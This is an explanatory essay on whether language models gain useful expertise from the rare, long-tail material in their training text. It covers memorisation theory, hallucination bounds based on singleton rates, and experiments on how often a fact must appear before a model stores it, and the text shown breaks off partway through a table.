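# Whether the long tail of human writing gives language models useful expertise on unusual problems

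## The claim, and three kinds of rarity

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train them on books, scientific papers, manuals, forum threads and much of the public web, which is more than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Most topics in that writing come up only rarely, and people disagree about whether models still gain usable expertise on unusual problems from it. The answer matters to anyone with a case that no colleague has seen before.

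The optimistic argument is that somebody has written about almost every odd situation, from an engine fault that appears only at altitude to an inheritance dispute over a beehive, and that models were trained on this writing. No single expert has read a comparable amount, so a model should be most valuable on problems beyond an individual expert's knowledge.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended a version of this claim for years. Fortune (2023) reported his explanation that many copies of one model can each learn from different material and share the results at once, as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. Hinton said this is how chatbots can know "so much more than any one person". A year later RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported his claim that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew thousands of times more than any one person because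 it had thousands of times more experience. In a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton allowed that a person still knows more in a few areas. When Bartlett asked for an example, Hinton chose interviewing chief executives, which Bartlett has done often.

That exception is larger than it seems, because somebody with an unusual problem looks for a person who has spent twenty years on that kind of problem. Hinton instead compares the model with one person across all subjects, and the model easily wins that comparison. His own example of where a specialist stays ahead is a craft learned by practice.

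### From training text to answers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word fragment averaging about three-quarters of an English word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The later stages, called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. When the assistant answers without search or supplied documents, it relies on recall from memory, meaning whatever training left in the parameters.

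Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to finish it. Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimated, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, that the version with 70 billion parameters stores about 0.07 bits per token. At that rate, it stores 35 bits from a page of 500 tokens, enough for four letters.

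The average is somewhat misleading, because a sentence repeated on a million websites needs to be stored only once, and many pages contain nothing worth keeping. Still, Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection". By contrast, when a document is pasted into the conversation, the model's working memory holds about 320 kilobytes for each of its tokens by Patel's figures, roughly 35 million times the average for a training token.

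What a model can recall also depends on how often each topic appeared in its training text, and these frequencies fall off steeply, following a power law. Suppose a collection covers a million topics, and the topic at rank *r* appears a million divided by *r* times, rounded down. The most common topic then appears a million times, the hundredth 10,000 times, and the hundred-thousandth ten times. The top hundred topics account for more than a third of all mentions. At the other end, 900,000 topics appear fewer than ten times each, and half a million of those appear only once. These 900,000 make up 90% of the topics and about 14% of the mentions.

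Real corpora follow this rule only roughly, but the pattern is common. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that natural datasets in general contain increasingly rare features that follow a power law, and that this explains why models improve so predictably as they get larger.

The long tail is the part of the curve that contains the 900,000, the many topics, facts and situations that each appear only a few times in the training text. Optimists focus on how much of the world the tail covers, while sceptics focus on how little text there is about any one part of it.

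### Facts, cases and skills

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of the tail's contents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reviewed the scattered research and chose an inclusive one, covering any low-frequency information. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sort the tail along four dimensions that often overlap:

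- **Linguistic:** languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, dialects, and speech that switches between languages.
- **Cultural:** customs and events from places with little presence online. Models rank American holidays by popularity accurately, and do much worse on those of Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.
- **Domain-specific:** rare diseases, local statutes, old crafts, and working procedures that practitioners seldom document.
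- **Temporal:** history that the modern web hardly discusses, together with events after the model's training ended.

Recent events fit awkwardly here. No amount of skill in learning from scarce text helps with text that did not exist yet.

This taxonomy sorts the tail by subject, but sorting it by what a correct answer requires is more useful for judging what a model can do with an unusual problem. The examples can all come from one field, hospital pharmacy.

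A *rare fact* is a specific piece of information that appears in few documents, such as the maximum daily dose of a drug that hardly anyone prescribes. Nobody can safely work out that dose from general principles. Unless the model learned it in training or looks it up, its answer is a guess.

An *unusual case* is a problem whose parts may be common but whose combination is rarely described. For example, a pregnant woman on dialysis who takes the antibiotic rifampicin for tuberculosis develops a blood clot. Textbooks discuss in detail clots in pregnancy, blood thinners in kidney failure, and how rifampicin speeds up the breakdown of other drugs, but few, if any, discuss all of these in one patient. A model could work out a sound plan without any record of such a patient, or it could recall every part correctly and miss how they interact.

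A *rare skill* is a general procedure that is rarely used in the training text. One example is using the size of a drug's molecule, how tightly it binds to blood proteins and how widely it spreads through the body to estimate how much of the drug a dialysis machine will remove. Anyone who knows this method can apply it to drugs that no dialysis study has covered.

Evidence about one of these kinds of rarity is a poor guide to the others. The number of documents that mention a drug helps predict whether a model will recall its dose limit, but not whether it can handle the pregnant patient, since there may be no documents about a case like hers whether or not the model can handle it. Badhe and colleagues touch on the same division when they mention "compositional rarity", an uncommon combination of known components, and count procedural knowledge within the domain-specific tail. In their legal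 example, models can do well on standardised bar exam questions yet frequently hallucinate (present false statements as fact) about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases.

### Whether rare text forces deeper learning

The most developed optimistic argument concerns skills more than facts. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made it in 2020 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI released its model GPT-3. Branwen measures a model's error in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the model would still need to identify each next character. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning that *e* is more common than *z*, and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers the error to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, associations between words to just under 3, and basic grammar and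 sense to about 2. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People doing the same task reach about 0.7.

The improvements that remain are numerically tiny. A model that picks pronouns at random, and so might write that Janelle ate ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, does worse by less than 0.02 bits per character than one that always gets them right. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died improves prediction by far less. But these small improvements require something like reasoning about causes, motives and the physical world, which is why Branwen says "The last bits are deepest." Critics of AI often say that only true generalisation can handle the long tail of situations a self-driving car meets. Branwen replies that, if so, a model that does handle the tail must have learned to generalise.

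In arithmetic, for example, a network can store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method for adding would take up, so early in training it memorizes additions. But internet-scale text contains far too many sums to memorize. Past some point, training settles on the general method because it can predict them all using less space.

Drawing an analogy with human decisions, Branwen concedes that some problems may come up so seldom that a learner can only memorise their answers. Flexible learning is useful in the middle of the range, where problems resemble one another without being the same. This fits the three kinds of rarity fairly well. A dose limit has no similar problems from which a model could infer it. The dialysis estimate has many, because it draws on chemistry and algebra that appear constantly in the text. The case of the pregnant patient probably falls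 somewhere in between.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong essay, questions whether better prediction will produce the abilities people want, since those abilities might depend on eliminating a last bit of error so small that no feasible increase in scale would reach it. Models have gained a great deal since GPT-3, so this has aged poorly as a general forecast, but the point about measurement still holds for rare facts. A ten-token fact that appears once in 15 trillion tokens accounts for less than a trillionth of the text, so the average error can keep falling whether or not the model ever learns it.

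### Forgetting, by accident and on purpose

The standard objection to the optimists is that models retain rare information poorly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) links a model's ability to answer a factual question to the number of relevant pretraining documents. Badhe and colleagues give a possible explanation. A fact's expected influence on the parameters is proportional to how often it appears, so a rare fact has little influence, and later training on more common material can overwrite its effect. The training objective also rewards generic guesses. For example, "peasant" is on average a good guess for the occupation of someone born in eighteenth-century France, even though it is wrong for the particular person in the question.

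Post-training may add to the damage. Badhe and colleagues write that it can push a model to hedge on obscure questions, decline to answer them, or fall back on a generic style that drops rare details. Karpathy, by contrast, recalls being surprised that a pretrained model could become conversational so quickly while keeping all its knowledge.

Karpathy, by contrast, told Patel that models are far too good at memorising, and can recite a random string after one or two passes of training on it. This need not contradict the reply about retention, since a string the model has just processed is easier to recall than a fact it was trained on trillions of tokens ago. But it does mean that rare material is not necessarily unlearnable.

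Karpathy's remedy is to deliberately remove most of a model's memory, leaving a "cognitive core" that has problem-solving strategies but little stored knowledge. A post of his quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Karpathy thinks stored knowledge holds models back because they rely on it when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He also thinks large models use most of their capacity to compress junk.

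If Karpathy is right, the tail belongs in a library, and a model needs only the skill to use one. This seems to work for the dose limit, where the model can get its search terms from the question. It works less well for a patient whose odd symptoms match an obscure poisoning, because a person or the model has to think of the poisoning before searching for it. Karpathy concedes part of this. He says a model that looked everything up could not think in its head, so the core would need a basic curriculum of knowledge, but not "esoteric knowledge". Unusual problems, however, may require that esoteric knowledge.

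### What nobody wrote down

All of these positions assume that the expertise is in the text. Justin Skycak denies this in *The LLM Training Corpus is a Small Subset of All Knowledge*, arguing that models learn from what people have written down publicly, but that most knowledge has not been recorded that way and people acquire it by working on messy problems in the world. Skycak doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could. The broader idea has long been known as tacit knowledge, or know-how that people use without putting it into words, and it worries those who build AI systems for companies. Jofia Jose Prakash (2026), in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, calls it the hardest requirement in that work.

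A repair job from the 1980s shows what such knowledge can look like. SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) retells it from the anthropologist Julian Orr, who studied photocopier technicians at Xerox. A machine was producing error codes that did not match its crashes. The company's documentation listed a fix for each code, so when the codes were misleading, the only option left was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was also baffled. For five hours the two men traded about a dozen stories of other copiers with similar symptoms, testing each against this machine, until they found the fault.

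A model trained on the manual would have failed there too. But the episode is in print because an anthropologist happened to be in the room, and technicians now share some of their stories on public forums, where a training crawl can collect them. So some knowledge that looks tacit is only unpublished, and some of it later gets written down. *The Long Tail* (2025) describes a more ordinary gap. Some medical terms are so uncommon in general web data that speech-recognition models do not easily learn them, which leaves a business for firms such as the Danish company Corti that specialise in medical language. The paper concludes that a model can cover the tail only if it has the data, however good its learning method is.

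### What "useful" would have to mean

A model can fall well short of Hinton's picture and still be worth consulting. One requirement is that it be right often enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can catch it. A one-in-five chance of naming the correct rare poison is valuable if a cheap blood test can confirm it. The same odds of giving the correct dose limit are worthless, because confirming the number means finding the document that states it, which makes the model's answer unnecessary.

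The model must also do better than whatever the person would otherwise use. A specialist at a teaching hospital may be able to ask a colleague down the corridor, while a rural clinic at night may have only a search engine or no help at all.

Finally, users have to be able to recognise the model's unreliable answers. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model 100 obscure questions and it gets 70 right. If the 30 errors read like the correct answers, the pharmacist has to check all 100. If the model instead answers "I don't know" to 28 of those 30 questions, only two of its remaining 72 answers are wrong, which makes it a good reference work for many purposes. It gets 70 right in both cases, but in the second it is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right.

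## What theory predicts about things seen once or a few times

Two results in learning theory apply to text that a model sees only once. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that when data have a long tail, a learner must memorise examples it sees only once to predict as accurately as possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model which reproduces the statistics of its training text will state falsehoods about some kinds of fact, at a rate that can be estimated by counting the examples that appear only once. The two results concern different facts, although the first seems encouraging for the long tail and the second discouraging.

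### Why a good learner memorises what it saw once

Feldman, then a researcher at Google, wanted to explain why neural networks fit their training data so closely, which textbook theory treats as a fault. Image classifiers often fit 95 to 100% of their training labels while getting only 50 to 80% of new images right. The same algorithms can fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large photo collection, even when researchers assign the labels at random. The classical advice is to constrain a model so that it learns patterns and ignores oddities, but the constraints on the best-performing networks are far too weak to stop them from fitting the oddities too.

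The proposed explanation is that every category contains many subgroups, most of them rare. Photos labelled "bird", for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. In a training set of *n* examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. Such a subgroup may be an outlier that will almost never come up again, in which case remembering its label is useless, or it may have a true frequency of around 1 in *n*, in which case it will probably come up again and remembering its label will help. The learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise them all to benefit from the ones that matter.

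Suppose a learner sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and the label of one kind gives no clue to the label of another. It trains on 1,000 photos. Half of all photos show one of 500 uncommon species, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half show one of 500,000 freak forms, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, about 684 kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, of which 184 are uncommon species and 500 are freak forms. If the learner memorises every label and guesses at random on kinds it has never seen, it gets about 34% of new photos wrong. If it memorises only the kinds it has seen at least twice and guesses on the rest, it gets about 43% wrong. Practically the whole difference comes from the 184 uncommon species, but the learner had no way to tell them from the 500 freak forms that also appeared once.

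Feldman proves a general version, in which the learner may know the overall shape of the frequencies but not which kind has which frequency. For any learning algorithm *A*:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[m₁(A)]

Here err(A) is the expected share of new examples that the algorithm gets wrong, and opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. E[m₁(A)] is the expected number of singletons (examples that appear exactly once in the training set) that the algorithm still mislabels after training. Each of these misses costs τ₁:

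τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. In words, τ₁ is the frequency to expect of a kind after seeing it exactly once in *n* examples. For the mushrooms it is about 0.00027. Mislabelling all 684 singletons would therefore cost 18 percentage points, and tossing a coin for them costs half of that.

A power law gives a similar result. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with each kind's frequency proportional to one divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher. Ignoring singletons would barely raise the error if every kind were either common or extremely rare. But a power law has kinds that appear about once in the training set, as long as its tail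 extends that far, so a larger training set mostly shifts the problem to rarer kinds.

Feldman defines a label as memorised if a model gets it right after training on that example but probably would not have otherwise. A model therefore needs to memorise a label only when it cannot infer the label from the rest of the data. When a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the model does best to memorise it, even though this means memorising some wrong labels too. A language model would likewise learn an obscure page's errors along with its facts, because no other page contradicts them.

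Several tests support the theory. Differentially private training prevents a model from memorising individual labels by limiting how much any one example can change it. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers, and other work found larger losses for poorly represented groups. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from image datasets, and accuracy fell significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists it as further support. The survey cautions that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that some proofs that it is necessary assume settings that may not resemble typical datasets.

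This result does not guarantee anything about language models, for two reasons. First, Feldman shows what the best accuracy requires, but a network with limited capacity may fall short of it. Second, when no two examples are identical, Feldman assumes that learning one example carries over to others in its subgroup. For a language model, this would mean that learning one sentence about an obscure drug helps it answer a differently worded question about that drug. But a model could learn to complete the sentence and still fail to answer the question.

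### Estimating what the text left out

The mushroom learner that memorises everything still gets 34% of new photos wrong, because 68% of them show kinds missing from its training set and it guesses only half of those correctly. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate that 68% from the training set alone, without knowledge of the true frequencies.

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next example will be of an unseen kind by dividing the number of singletons by the number of examples. For the mushrooms, that is 684 divided by 1,000. The method works because if we set aside one training photo at random, the other 999 lack its kind exactly when the photo is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the rate at which a photo is new to a collection of 999, which is almost the same as the rate for a collection of 1,000.

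The method works for a distribution of any shape, provided the examples are independent draws from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives from earlier work that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from *N* examples is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 0.05 percentage points for 100 million.

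### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They assume conditions that favour the model, in which the training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each, the world does not change, and no user asks a misleading question.

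Suppose 20% of the lunch statements in the training text appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of future lunch statements in text of this kind will be new to the model. A model that matches the statistics of the text must therefore produce unseen lunch statements about 20% of the time. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the plausible false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false.

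The problem is that good prediction and truthful writing come apart here. A phone keyboard does well to offer "sandwich" after "tuna", but a made-up sentence about somebody's sandwich is almost certainly false. In its simplest form, the bound of Kalai and Vempala holds with probability at least 99%:

false-statement rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

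Miscalibration here measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the average frequency in real writing, within each group of statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. The third term is tiny wherever falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, and the fourth shrinks as the number of documents *n* grows. The proof also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Other versions of the bound relax this assumption.

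### The singleton-rate theorem

Kalai and Vempala left out questions, and any option of declining to answer them. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025. In their setting, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks one of these as correct, independently of all other questions. The training data are *N* correct responses to questions, some of which may be "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99%:

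err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the share of the model's responses that are false, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text.
- K is the number of wrong answers to a question, taking the question that has the fewest. The 2 above it counts the acceptable responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for an unrepresentative sample, with ln N the natural logarithm of *N*.
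- δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. Take every response to which the model gives a probability above 1/K. δ is the gap between how often such responses occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the real text.

The proof starts from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/K. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. Training cannot depend on answers that were missing from the data, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. No method of judging can beat a coin toss on such questions on average, so the error rate is at least one half for judging and at least about one for writing.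 The model must therefore be wrong on nearly all the unseen questions it would have to answer to match the text, and the singleton rate estimates how many of these questions there are.

Birthdays fit the setting well. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4 and its square root is 10,000, which makes the third term 0.0146. This gives:

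err ≥ 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ = 0.180 − δ

A model with δ = 0 would state a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The paper's introduction leaves the correction terms out of this example, so its figure is 20%.

With the singleton rate still at 20%, the result depends heavily on the number of statements:

| Birthday statements (N) | Third term | Lowest possible error if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
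| 10,000 | 0.903 | no limit (the formula gives −0.708) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 19.3% |

At a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate does not rise above zero until there are about 330,000 statements, so at 10,000 it places no constraint on a model. Even if all 10,000 were singletons, the bound would be only 9%. Many specialist subjects may have fewer than 330,000 statements for any one type of fact. A model might still do very badly on those subjects, but this theorem cannot show it.

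Kalai and colleagues also prove that the limit is nearly tight. They describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error, again with probability at least 99%, satisfies:

err ≤ sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N

where *L* is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. In the example with 100 million birthdays, this comes to 20.1%. The model in question memorises every answer in its training data, including those that appeared once. When it has seen no answer, it declines as often as the text would and otherwise picks a day at random.

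This construction reconciles the two strands of theory. The errors that the theorem guarantees fall on birthdays the text never gave. The number of singletons only indicates how many of those birthdays there are, and the theorem does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong. Feldman's ideal learner, like this model, memorises what it saw and guesses the rest. Both theories therefore allow a model to know a dose limit that appears in one document.

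### Where the theorem stops

The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, and many things people ask about are not arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 252395, which a model that has learned how numbers work can state safely even if nobody has written it down before. They also exclude facts about what someone had for lunch if that person eats the same thing in the same place every day. The theorem therefore doesn't cover rare skills, such as estimating how much of a drug a dialysis machine removes, or unusual cases whose answer follows from familiar parts. A model may still fail at these for other reasons, such as a poor grasp of the underlying rule.

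The theorem also allows for a model that makes no errors, if δ is large. Suppose post-training teaches the birthday model to answer when it has seen the birthday and to decline otherwise. The real text gives dates in the 20% of cases where this model declines, so δ is about 0.20 and the lower limit on errors disappears. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

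A model can become more truthful by becoming less calibrated in the theorem's sense, which is how closely its output matches the frequencies in its training text. The pharmacist in the previous section needs calibration in another sense, a match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that declines to give a birthday it hasn't learned departs from the training text, which would have given a date, and is more useful for doing so. Post-training often fails to produce such a model, partly because common scoring rules reward guessing.

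The limit is also only a minimum, and a model can make many more errors. The singleton rate for country capitals is practically zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications appear several times, on authors' websites, in their CVs and in library indexes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause is the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theory therefore gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that the text states several times. If models often make such errors, the cause lies in their capacity or their training.

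### A test with films and invented biographies

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports the first experiments on how singletons, calibration and false statements are related. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A typical error would be crediting *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan. By changing how often records were repeated, they could set the share of singletons anywhere from 0 to 100%.

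As that share rose, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to derive a formula for predicting error rates from this because the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model and the data.

They then changed calibration while holding singletons fixed. Giving extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of a training set, made the model overconfident about those records and in some cases halved its false statements. This is strong evidence that calibration affects how often a model makes false statements, at least in a very simple model.

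The second set of experiments used four small pretrained language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2. Miao and Kearns trained them further on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The share of biographies that were singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and made fewer false statements. In one run on the smaller T5, with about 28% singletons, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

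In GPT-2, extra repetition late in training increased false statements, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%. Today's chatbots mostly share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller figure is more relevant. These experiments also tested further training on a narrow set of made-up facts, which is very different from pretraining on the web. Kalai and colleagues write that the work "largely corroborates" their theory, which seems fair for the direction of the effects.

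The remedy does little for anyone who wants expertise from the long tail. Miao and Kearns think it works because it makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned with high confidence and less likely to produce uncertain statements, among which singletons and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart. The model produces fewer false statements mainly because it produces fewer statements about rare things. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating the singletons themselves would work better, but did not test this.

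## Training experiments that control how often something appears

In theory, a model can know a fact it saw once, but a real network may not. Researchers can test this by inventing facts or tasks that exist nowhere else, inserting them into the training text at a chosen frequency, and training the model themselves. If recall then changes with frequency, nothing else about the facts can explain the change. The drawback is that the models are small and the material is artificial.

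### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store, in bits. They invented up to 20 million people and trained models from scratch only on short biographies of them. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The working city followed from the employer, but Allen-Zhu and Li drew the other details at random, so a model could not infer any of those from the rest. They used a model's accuracy on these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

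Each biography contains about 48 bits of information, excluding the name. The birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, accounts for 16 of them. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models across a wide range of sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters can therefore store roughly four million of these biographies after 1,000 appearances each, or two million after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more information than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

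*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports a similar capacity, which rises from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per parameter as the number of facts grows and is at least 2 from 1,560 facts onward. So large models have room for much of the long tail. But these figures describe what a model can hold after many exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li call a fact "rare" if it has 100 exposures, while a singleton gets one per pass through the training text.

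A model can also store a sentence without being able to use it. An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), describes models pretrained on biographies and then trained on questions about some of the people. The models correctly answered over 96.6% of questions about the remaining people when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, compared with 9.7% when each person had a single biography.

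This suggests that models learn singletons poorly, since each has only one wording. However, accuracy with single biographies rose above 85% when pretraining included questions about some of the people from the start. Ordinary web text contains many questions with answers, so the lower figure may underestimate a real model's accuracy.

### What one exposure leaves behind

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into the training of an ordinary language model. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training text and copies saved at many points during training. Chang and colleagues resumed training from copies that had seen 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and added passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once.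 Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time. (In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters once.)

The researchers then tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of each test sentence. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

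Each exposure raised the probability immediately, and it fell as training moved on to other text. The rise was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements, although the model lost the combined knowledge more slowly. Each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost roughly the same share of the original gain. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than rewording, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods were at a similar level.

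Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between mentions of a fact at which a model can still learn it. If the gap is longer, the model loses everything it gained from one mention before it sees the next, however long training lasts. This would explain why models recall rare facts poorly, but the researchers extrapolated the threshold from forgetting curves and expect it to vary with the kind of fact. The threshold also depends on training settings. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated time to complete forgetting became dozens of times shorter.

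The version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the version with 1 billion, but copies already trained on more text gained no more than earlier ones. In a much simpler experiment, networks did get better at memorising during training. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, with frequencies that followed a power law. In the 12-layer networks, a string ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations, so the network memorised it after about twice as many steps instead of ten times as many. Once trained on one set of strings, the largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings from a new set after a single presentation.

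This supports Karpathy's remark that models can recite a random string after one or two passes. OLMo may already have acquired most of this ability by 170 billion tokens, which would reconcile the two findings, but neither experiment tested that. Nguyen and colleagues' networks also forgot the old strings after training on the new ones.

### Competition with the rest of the text

When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful token to a training set of biographies, the model's capacity to store useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Placing a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address would identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100 appearances to a factor of 2, because the model learned which text was worth storing.

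Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mixture of real web text and invented biographies of 1.28 million people. When the biographies made up 30% of the mixture, the model recalled almost nothing from them, but at 40% it recalled 80%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters still had near-zero recall after training on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

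Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so training fills it with whatever most reduces the average error, and a pattern that helps on millions of web pages is worth more than a stranger's birthday. A fact earns a place only if its share of the training text exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the model, *M*:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here *f* is the threshold, and α measures how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In their experiments the exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer.

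A model can therefore learn more facts when its developers discard some of them. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of the people in the data for the 410-million-parameter model, so that each came up more often, recall rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, recall was again near zero. Three thousand exposures may therefore have no effect in one mixture even though far fewer are enough in another.

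### Larger models and rare skills

Biographies test only the recall of rare facts, whereas *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model learns a rare skill. It starts from the observation that a small model can often learn a task when trained on it alone, yet fail to learn it when the task is a minor part of a large training mixture. The small model has enough parameters, so something about the mixture must prevent it from learning the task.

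They first trained simple networks on up to 32 numerical prediction tasks at once. Solving each task requires several features, meaning quantities that the network computes from its input, and the network's width limits how many features it can hold. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

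The strength of a feature is how much it contributes to solving its task. Suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and the features of both have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ranking is then:

| Feature | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
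| Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

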